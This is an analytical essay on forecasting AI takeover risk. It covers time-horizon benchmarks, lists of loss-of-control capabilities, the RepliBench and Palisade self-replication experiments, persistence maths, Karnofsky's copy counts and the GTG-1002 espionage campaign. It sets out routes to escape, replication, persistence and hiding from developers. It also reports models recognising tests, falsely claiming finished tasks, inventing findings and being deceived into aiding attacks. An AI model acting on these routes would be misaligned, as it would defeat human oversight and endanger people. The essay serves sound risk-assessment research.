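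Its makers present each scenario as one of many possibilities and say they can't predict how a takeover would unfold, but they claim that such scenarios become possible once AI systems have the listed capabilities. That claim is hard to test if nobody knows how strong each capability must be to count.

### METR's time horizons

METR estimates how long each of its test tasks would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That would be at least 40% on TakeOverBench's scale, compared with the 12% in the table.

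The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that a stricter version of the measure, requiring 80% success, doubles every 4.2 months. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach 40 hours around August or September. METR could not confirm this because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

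A time horizon of 40 hours would also be less impressive than it sounds, because the model would fail half the time. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. If it completes half of its 16-hour tasks, the share of 40-hour tasks it completes is

$$0.5^{40/16} \approx 0.18$$

For a 160-hour task, about a month of work, the share is one in a thousand. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes would do better.

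Most of METR's tasks are in software and similar technical fields. Shevlane and colleagues define long-horizon planning more broadly, as planning that works in unfamiliar settings and against adversaries. A commenter on the TakeOverBench announcement pointed out that people can't start viable companies with plans that take only about a week. The commenter argued that AI systems with a 40-hour horizon would have to use their own advantages and overcome weaknesses, such as poor performance against opponents, to do as much while continuously evading detection. The time horizon is therefore better evidence of how much technical work people can delegate to an AI than of whether it could plan a takeover.

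### Three lists compared

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties. The table compares both lists with the 2023 list and groups similar items under one name.

| Capability or property | 2023 list | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Uuk and colleagues |
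|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting autonomously | yes | yes | yes |
| Deception | yes | yes | yes |
| Persuasion | yes | yes | yes |
| Situational awareness | yes | yes | yes |
| Self-proliferation or autonomous replication | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyber-offence | yes | | |
| Weapons acquisition | yes | | |
| Political strategy | yes | | |
| AI development | yes | | |
| Theory of mind (inferring what people think) | | yes | |
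| Oversight evasion | | yes | |
| Reward hacking | | | yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | | | yes |
| Self-preservation | | | yes |

Five items are on all three lists. Some differences are only in naming, since the 2023 definition of deception already includes predicting how a lie will affect someone. Others reflect the outcome the authors had in mind. A list can leave out weapons if it covers only loss of control, but not if it also covers misuse.

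A route to catastrophe may not need all five items that the lists share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the danger also depends on how important the systems an AI works with are, what it can access and what it has permission to do. An AI with an administrator's password may not need to hack anything. Experts therefore can't determine which combination of capabilities is necessary by studying the AI alone. According to the report, loss of control would also require an AI to use several capabilities in sequence, over a long time and in the real world, which the systems it assessed could not yet do. Even if experts agreed on thresholds, capabilities might interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a system has crossed them.

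### Grading the evidence

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of their eight properties. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each point as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient and settled disagreements by majority vote.

A single insufficient rating makes a study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings are doubtful, the evidence is "weakly plausible" when the study found the property and "weakly implausible" when it did not. If most are reasonable, the evidence is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". METR's 2025 study of time horizons, for example, received three doubtful ratings, so it counts as weakly plausible evidence that AI systems can act autonomously.

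Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property. They rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. They rated autonomous replication speculative, because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it, and situational awareness weakly implausible. These grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean "unlikely". The grades also depend on how strict the raters are. With stricter ratings, six properties would be speculative, and only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. With more generous ratings, strategic deception and autonomous action would become highly plausible, and situational awareness would become weakly plausible.

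Uuk and colleagues took their properties, including situational awareness, from scenarios that present them as necessary for loss of control. The evidence for situational awareness is negative, which suggests that it is the weak link, but the studies cover systems only up to mid-2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence about the model's goals. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but it is the part an AI would need to behave well only while people are watching.

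Uuk and colleagues did not combine the eight grades into a single grade for loss of control. The scenarios treat the properties as necessary, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient together, and no tested model describes how they combine. One property may depend on another. For example, an AI has to recognise a test before it can deliberately do badly on it. An AI may also need harmless skills, such as searching the web, to use a dangerous one. Testing each property separately could therefore understate or overstate the risk.

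Some of the properties may not be necessary either. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the way developers reward an AI. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that fits the training but goes wrong elsewhere. In one experiment, an AI learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old place. Either failure could give an AI a harmful goal, so a route needs at most one of them, and neither if a person deliberately gives the AI a harmful goal. Requiring all eight properties would therefore make loss of control look harder than it is.

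### Routes that nobody has thought of

A more radical objection is that no list can cover what a superhuman planner might do. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if people can't foresee all the strategies open to it. He imagines someone from the tenth century trying to guess how people in the twentieth century cool their houses. That person might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. Even a drawing of an air conditioner wouldn't help, because without knowing the physics, that person couldn't tell that the machine would produce cold air.

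In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a chess engine. A human player can't predict the engine's moves but can predict that it will win. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make the same comparison and call it "futile" to try to anticipate how a superintelligence might escape control or harm people. They warn that any countermeasure could fail against a strategy nobody foresaw.

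Yet they then describe three steps that such an AI might take. It would first plan carefully and acquire resources and skills, then gain influence through manipulation, bribery or hacking, and finally disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered pathogens. They also argue that an AI could not escape human control by itself if developers gave it expert knowledge in one field and none in areas such as persuasion and hacking. They name two exceptions: several narrow AIs might work together, or one might build a more capable version of itself. In both cases the missing capability comes from another AI system, a possibility that the weakest-link argument's third premise rules out.

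The chess comparison suggests a reply to the objection. Nobody can predict how an engine will play, but the rules of chess guarantee that it can't checkmate with only a king, however well it plays. Similarly, a list might name something that every route to catastrophe needs, including routes nobody has imagined. For example, an AI that can't affect anything outside its own computer can't take over the world.

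Requirements this secure are usually too general to be useful. Every AI that people use affects the world, if only through what it tells them. More specific requirements, such as persuasion, are easier to withhold or test for, but an AI is more likely to find a way around them. People also know all the rules of chess, while the tenth-century observer in Yudkowsky's example doesn't know the rule that makes the air conditioner work.

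The objection is strongest for an AI that can plan far better than its evaluators, and such an AI would already have one of the nine listed capabilities to an extreme degree. Evaluators are more likely to anticipate what a weaker planner might do, although they can still miss routes.

### How omissions change the date

A list of dangerous capabilities can lead to an estimate of the first dangerous date that is too late if it leaves out a route to catastrophe, or too early if it leaves out something that a listed route requires.

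Suppose a list contains one route, which needs hacking, which arrives in 2029, and planning, which arrives in 2031. The computed date is 2031, when both are available. If the route also needs help with laboratory work, which arrives in 2035, the computed date is four years too early. If the route is correct but the list omits another that needs only persuasion, which arrives in 2028, the computed date is three years too late.

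This holds in general. Let R be the set of all routes and R′ the routes on the list. A minimum over fewer routes can't be earlier, so

$$\min_{r \in R'}\ \max_{c \in r}\ t(c,r)\ \ge\ \min_{r \in R}\ \max_{c \in r}\ t(c,r)$$

Now let r′ be the listed requirements of a route whose full set is r. A maximum over fewer requirements can't be later, so

$$\max_{c \in r'}\ t(c,r)\ \le\ \max_{c \in r}\ t(c,r)$$

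An omission may also make no difference, as when the missing route opens after one that is on the list.

Showing that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe requires checking every route and finding at least one requirement in each that the system doesn't meet. A single route is enough to show that it could cause one, provided all the requirements are known and met. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the claim of safety, because unknown routes might be open. A sceptic who thinks TakeOverBench has left out computing power is disputing the claim of danger.

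Taking the minimum also gives the most incomplete list too much influence. Suppose ten routes all open in 2035, and an analyst gets nine of them right but forgets the slowest requirement of the tenth. If that route then appears to open in 2029, the analyst will forecast 2029. TakeOverBench's self-improvement scenario has the shortest list of requirements, so it is the one to check first when using the site to forecast the first dangerous date.

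### Routes without a hostile planner

All three lists leave out some routes by design. Shevlane and colleagues exclude "structural" risks, which depend mainly on how AI interacts with politics, the economy and society. The capability list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers AI systems that actively undermine control. Like Uuk and colleagues' list, it leaves out passive loss of control, in which competition and trust lead people to hand over decisions they can then no longer supervise.

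This route only requires an AI that is good and cheap enough for people to rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that people lose skills and vigilance when they rely on AI. In one study, after three months of working with AI, clinicians had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. These are small effects on individuals, far short of a society that can't take back control. But they suggest that the timing of a passive loss of control depends more on what people choose to delegate than on which capability matures last.

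*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a related route. It distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Its thought experiment, set in 2040, describes disruptions that no AI planned. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

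The formula for the first dangerous date doesn't fit this case, because the damage adds up. Suppose society collapses once damage reaches 100 points. Five kinds of disruption each add 4 points a year, and society repairs 10 points a year, so collapse comes after ten years. Without one of the five, damage would grow by 6 points a year and collapse would come after about 17 years. Without three, society would repair damage faster than it occurred and would never collapse. No single disruption is necessary, and more of one can make up for less of another.

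The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's case is the claim that the collapse would be irreversible. Societies have recovered from wars, epidemics and depressions, and she describes a possible scenario without estimating how likely it is. Accumulating damage is therefore a more convincing route to a sub-existential catastrophe than to extinction.

Shevlane and colleagues also exclude harm that occurs because an AI system isn't capable enough at an important task. For example, if a company lets an AI run a power grid and the AI handles rare faults badly, it could cause a blackout that a more capable system would have prevented.

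## RepliBench and the chain of capabilities for autonomous replication

An AI system replicates autonomously if it copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. All three lists of dangerous capabilities treat this as one item, but it is a chain of several. The system needs a copy of its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), computers to run them on, the skill to install them there, and some way to stop people from switching the copies off. Replication seems to fail if any one of these is missing, so it looks like the clearest case of a conjunctive route.

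### Four capabilities and twenty evaluations

To build AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark for autonomous replication, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used a modified fault tree. They divided replication into four capabilities:

- Obtaining weights: getting its own weights out of the place where the developer keeps them.
- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies.
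- Replicating onto compute: installing working copies on new machines.
- Persistence: keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

RepliBench then splits each capability into parts small enough to test, which gives 20 evaluations. (AISI's announcement puts the number of tasks at 65 in the text and 86 in a diagram caption.) In one evaluation the model has to open an account with a cloud-computing company, and in another it has to set up a copy of itself that can make a further copy. All the evaluations ran in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

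AISI scored the models by "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of tries would score 50%, so the measure overstates the chance of success for a system that people would shut down after its first failure.

The best of the seven models AISI tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The models did well at tasks with clearly defined interfaces, such as using cloud companies' websites or making cryptocurrency payments, and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they all failed the "know your customer" test, a simple version of the identity check banks run on new clients. They also had trouble setting up copies that would keep running and getting model weights past realistic security.

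AISI concluded from the benchmark that a model that fails any one of these tasks probably can't replicate. It limited this weakest-link claim to its own breakdown of the problem, and did not claim that a model that passed every test could replicate.

### Rising scores on the component tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running.

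AISI still thought that these models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. The tests are also simplified versions of the real tasks. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show whether a model would try to replicate. AISI had seen no model attempt it spontaneously, but its *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that have since taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test.

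The 60% is an average, so a high score on one evaluation makes up for a low score on another. A model that always passed seven of the 11 evaluations and never passed the other four would score 64%. If those four covered persistence, the model could not replicate.

### Complete replications in 2026

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested several stages together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They instructed an AI agent to break into a second machine and install a complete working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The rates below exclude attempts in which the agent refused the task.

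| Model | Released | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open weights | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The improvement within a year is too large to be due to chance. But only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Refusals also affect the results. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 15% of all 82.

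Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India, within 2 hours and 41 minutes and without human intervention. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model on three targets, each with a different flaw, the success rate fell from 19% on the first to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

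The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software and a stored password exposed in a way that is rare in real applications. The researchers also gave the agents the target's address and made sure it had a powerful enough graphics processor. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

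### Why success at each part may not add up

In the first test, the larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but found the files to copy in only 26%. Most of the drop occurred when the agent that had broken in handed the job to a second agent, which was supposed to do the copying. Separate tests of hacking and installation would have missed this, because each would have started with the handover already complete. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to agents running out of working memory or to transfers timing out. They distinguish these from limits on capability, but either kind of failure prevents the model from being copied.

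Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, gained full control of the target in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in only 58% of runs but produced a working copy in 33%.

Success rates also multiply along a chain. A model that scores 50% on pass@10 at each of four stages has about a 6% chance of completing all four with ten tries at each, and about a one in 50,000 chance with one try at each.

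Even a laboratory test of the whole chain can't fully show whether an AI could replicate on the internet, and researchers can't responsibly find out by releasing a replicating AI. Uuk and colleagues, who rated the evidence for replication "speculative" based on earlier systems, point out that for this reason, strong evidence about real conditions may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties.

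### How a system can bypass a stage it fails

AISI concluded from the failed identity checks that models would have great difficulty using ordinary financial services "without human enablers". The agents in the Palisade experiment did not need a bank account, because they took over a computer instead of renting one. The Qwen models did not have to get past a developer's security either. In some runs, an agent downloaded the weights from a public website, unprompted, instead of copying them from its own machine. Two of the capabilities that AISI identified had therefore become optional.

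A person can also complete the stages that the AI can't. Someone who wanted to release a replicating AI could download a model, rent the first computer for it and start it. According to Air and colleagues, a processor that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1–2 an hour.

With these alternatives, the chain looks like this:

(own weights are public OR system steals them OR system is already running where they are) AND (system buys computing power OR takes it over OR a person provides it) AND install copies AND keep them running

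Some alternatives are much worse than others. An AI that can't get its own weights could in principle train a successor on its own output. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can reproduce and even evolve this way, but that reproducing by teaching remains technically and economically infeasible for large ones. The AI could also run its copies through the developer's ordinary paid service, but the developer could then cut them all off at once.

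A failed test may not show that the model lacks the skill. AISI saw some models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, and others notice they were in a simulation and refuse to continue. This is a serious problem for a safety argument based on inability, because a model that won't do something in a test may do it elsewhere.

### Persistence as the gating stage

The stage that gates the route depends on where the AI starts.

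| Starting point | Weights | Computing power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model escaping its developer | must be stolen | must be bought or taken over | developer's security, then persistence |
| Open-weight model released by a person | free | first machine provided | finding more machines, then persistence |
| Agents already running inside an AI company | already there | already there | persistence |

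Every route to autonomous replication includes persistence, the stage with the weakest evidence of success. The models AISI tested were poor at it in 2025, and Air and colleagues did not test whether the copies in their study could survive an attempt to remove them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the last line of the table. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the report's assessment of the AI agents they use internally. A "rogue deployment" is a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. But the agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to make it withstand a serious investigation, according to a summary in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Vermes, in *Top AI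 Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, reports that METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

How long a copy has to persist depends on how fast it spreads. As in an epidemic, the population grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. Suppose a copy attempts one replication an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, as the larger Qwen model did on its third target. It would need to survive for about 17 hours to replace itself. If defenders remove copies after 12 hours, each makes 0.7 new copies on average and the population dies out. If they take ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time that businesses need to detect an intrusion, each makes about 14. These figures assume an endless supply of easy targets, so they greatly overstate how fast a real population would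 grow.

### From many copies to a takeover

An AI that replicated successfully would not thereby control anything. AISI thinks the consequences could be as minor as those of a malignant spam bot or as serious as costly cyberattacks. A takeover by sheer numbers would need far more copies than anyone is likely to find room for on hacked servers, and Karnofsky offers a calculation of where they might come from. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, and once training is over, the developer can use the same computers to run copies:

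$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{computing power used for training}}{\text{computing power to run one copy for a year}}$$

Karnofsky considers an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and assumes that a company develops it around 2036. He uses cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

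The number of copies falls in proportion if each needs more computing power. If each needed ten times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there would be tens of millions. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a lower count and an earlier date in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that computer clusters of around 2027 could run millions of instances of a powerful model, each working at roughly 10–100 times human speed, although the physical world may slow them down.

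In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies copy AIs because doing so is profitable, so AIs can reach these numbers without replicating autonomously. An AI could have a population of millions even if it failed every test in RepliBench. Another might pass them all but spread to only a few hundred servers and achieve very little.

The AIs would still have to survive once people tried to switch them off. Karnofsky thinks they would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build military equipment. Human allies, recruited through promises, deception or threats, could buy or rent it in their own names. Alternatively, the AIs could use a company's servers for their plans while appearing to do their jobs. In either case, people would help the AIs persist, some of them without knowing it.

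Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the premise that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do so. If one in a million of the 300 million copies revealed the plan, people would receive 300 warnings. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, since revolutions also tend to break out quickly once the rebels see a chance of success.

### Power, chips and repairs

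Every copy of an AI needs electricity and a working chip, and for now people provide both. Sceptics of a rapid takeover argue that this dependence is the main obstacle. If an AI killed or disabled most of humanity, power grids would fail within days or weeks. A war or epidemic on that scale would also stop the trade that chip factories depend on. To outlast humanity, an AI would first need physical self-sufficiency, the last of Vermeer's four requirements for extinction. It would have to run its own power supply, make or salvage its own hardware, and repair both. Learning to do this would take practice.

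One reply is that the threshold for self-sufficiency may be much lower than a modern economy. Suppose everyone dies and a single AI of human level survives on one chip, with a solar panel that works without the grid and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses and data centres, repair each other and build new robots from scrap. Each chip they connect can run another copy. The AI can't yet manufacture chips, but it may have a long time to learn. If half of its chips fail every h years, it starts with N₀ and it needs at least N₁, it has

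$$h \times \log_2\frac{N_0}{N_1}$$

years. With 100 million salvaged chips, a minimum of 10,000 and half of them failing every five years, it has about 66 years. It could also use slower and simpler manufacturing methods than today's factories, because it would have no competitors.

The thought experiment assumes most of what it needs to show. It assumes that one chip is enough for human-level intelligence, whereas the most capable current models may need a lot of specialised hardware. It also assumes robots that can do varied repair work in wrecked buildings, starting with the home solar systems, many of which shut down when the grid does. If both assumptions hold, the AI needs only a few competent robots to meet the sceptic's requirement, but if the robots are too clumsy, it loses power even with millions of working chips within reach.

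An AI that kept people working would not need the robots. It could pay workers, deceive them or threaten them, as human rulers do. Stalin could not have run the Soviet Union's power stations himself, but he gained control of a state whose workers kept them running. An AI might gain political control in a similar way and automate the economy afterwards. It could do without people only once it was physically self-sufficient, which might be decades after it took power. Until then, power workers and chip engineers could bring it down by refusing to work, provided they knew what they were working for and enough of them refused at once.

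## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and the capabilities that human operators supply

People can deliberately supply whatever an AI system lacks. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers broke into a handful of them.

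According to Anthropic, its AI model Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation. They decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators also had to deceive Claude by telling it that it was helping a legitimate security firm test defences.

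The percentages don't measure how necessary each contribution was. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software framework that gave Claude its tasks, which people did. He estimates that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, but it still needed a human operator. Anthropic does not say whether its 80–90% figure includes the work of building the framework.

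Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

A few minutes of checking can make an unreliable system much more useful. Suppose an operation has four stages, and an AI succeeds at each with a probability of 60% but always reports success. If a person spots every false report and makes the AI try that stage once more, the chance of completing the operation rises from

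$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13 \qquad\text{to}\qquad (1 - 0.4^2)^4 \approx 0.50$$

The person does only a small part of the work but almost quadruples the chance of success. (As with any retry, this assumes that the failures are a matter of luck.)

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. He also considered the techniques ordinary. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

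TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that security company founder Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else can. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that Claude's unreliability may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

Anthropic has not published all of its evidence that China was behind the campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fitted the interests of the Chinese Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American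 model, and suspected that they wanted to be noticed. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that the country does not support hacking.

These doubts don't weaken the case as an example of human help, because if AI did less than Anthropic claims, the human operators did more. The doubts matter more for uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with AI than with the tools they already have. A handful of successes against 30 targets is not obviously better than what a state agency could have managed without Claude.

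### What later cases add

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. It differed from them in having a framework that let Claude carry out many stages in sequence. The hackers' technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the other components of the score. This is weak evidence that skill no longer matters, because the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail.

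Guru and colleagues calculate the score by adding its components. Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is missing. If a user without malicious intent accidentally produces a working cyberweapon, multiplying gives a score of zero, but Anthropic can still see from the added score what the model can do. Adding is useful to a company looking for early signs of danger, because someone else might later supply the intent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

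Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. A Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates targeted about 50. A lone French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 political and related targets. The activist used access keys stolen from other customers and so paid nothing for the AI.

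Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse. In them, individuals did work that used to take teams, which is different from novices doing the work of experts. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company, and the activist wrote specialised software.

Even in the most automated operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

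Two of the propaganda operations show how much depends on what the user already has. A French advertising company used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but few real people seem to have noticed. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material for an established radio station, which broadcast it every day. Both had a model that could write propaganda, but only the Russian-speaking operator had an audience. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic disrupted the French operation early.

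### Human-directed and autonomous requirements

The table divides the contributions to the GTG-1002 campaign. The entry on legal cover assumes that Anthropic is right about the Chinese state's involvement.

| What the humans brought | What the model brought |
|---|---|
| A goal: collecting intelligence | Searching many networks at once |
| The choice of targets | Finding weaknesses and breaking in |
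| Money and access to Claude | Speed, with several requests per second at the peak |
| Servers and the framework that organised the work | Memory of each operation over several days |
| Judgement about when to proceed and which results to believe | Sorting the stolen data |
| Legal cover from a state unlikely to prosecute them | Records for the next operator |
| A use for the stolen information | |

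An AI that ran such a campaign alone would also have to supply the capabilities in the left-hand column. It would need its own goal for which the information was useful, and the judgement to notice its own false reports. It would have to pay for servers or take them over. It would also need to hide its activity from its developer, whose computers it might be running on.

Discovery would also set back an AI acting alone more than it set back GTG-1002's human operators. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the group and banning its accounts, but the hackers remained free, presumably kept the stolen data, and could switch to another model. Anthropic also found signs that they had handed their access to some victims' networks to other teams. If a developer shut down an AI acting alone, the AI could continue only through copies elsewhere, so it would also have to solve the problem of persistence.

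Vermeer gave four requirements for extinction in Scientific American. The campaign's operators supplied one of them, the objective, themselves, and they did not need another, an AI that could carry on without people. But they had to get the model to cooperate, an obstacle that an AI acting on its own goal would not face. A developer can therefore block some human-directed routes to catastrophe by training a model to refuse, even if the model has every capability the user wants.

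### How the requirement depends on the user

Let r be the set of capabilities that a route requires, and h the set that the user and existing tools already provide. The AI only has to supply the capabilities that are in r but not in h, written r \ h. With t(c, r) as before for the date at which AI reaches the threshold for capability c, the route opens to this user at

$$T(h) = \max_{c \in r \setminus h} t(c, r) \ \le\ \max_{c \in r} t(c, r)$$

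The right-hand side is the date when the route opens to an AI that must supply every capability itself. If the model cooperates, human help can make the route possible earlier than that, but not later. A user who already has every capability can take the route without AI.

The example below applies this to data theft on a large scale. The dates are invented.

| Required capability | AI can supply it from | State agency | Criminal group | Lone novice |
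|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work on many targets | 2029 | needs AI | needs AI | needs AI |
| Checking the results | 2031 | has it | needs AI | needs AI |
| Choosing targets and using the proceeds | 2033 | has it | has it | needs AI |
| Avoiding arrest | 2036 | has it | has it | needs AI |
| **Route opens** | | **2029** | **2031** | **2036** |

The state agency has analysts, money and protection from prosecution, and uses AI to attack more targets than its staff could manage alone. Its staff can also concentrate on the decisions they don't hand to AI, which is the "focus" mechanism in the O-ring models.

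The criminal group knows whom to extort and how to get paid, but it may not understand every network it enters. Anthropic found that criminals often left such details to the AI.

The novice needs the AI for nearly everything, but he still provides a goal and an account, and he can restart the AI if it fails. It therefore has less to do than it would in an autonomous campaign. If he doesn't mind being arrested, the date moves from 2036 to 2033. He could also settle for a simpler crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware (software that locks victims' files until they pay).

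An early date doesn't necessarily mean a large uplift. The state agency needs the least from AI because it could already steal data, and AI mainly makes it faster and cheaper. The novice needs the most but gains an ability he didn't have, and there are far more novices than state agencies. To estimate how much AI adds to the danger, a forecaster therefore has to consider who gains access as well as the earliest date.

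*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument with an analogy. Each person or organisation starts with part of a ladder, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. The height of the gate at the top represents how hard the harmful act is, not how much damage it does. CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model.

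The analogy can mislead if it makes the rungs seem interchangeable. AI could explain uranium enrichment perfectly to an amateur, but the amateur would still have no uranium or centrifuges. A state with a civilian nuclear industry might gain more from the same explanation because it already has the material and equipment that AI can't provide.

### People as weak links

Replacing human accomplices with AI also removes a safeguard, because accomplices can refuse to take part, quarrel over money or go to the police. If each of ten members of a conspiracy has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If AI does the work of nine of them, that chance rises to 95%.

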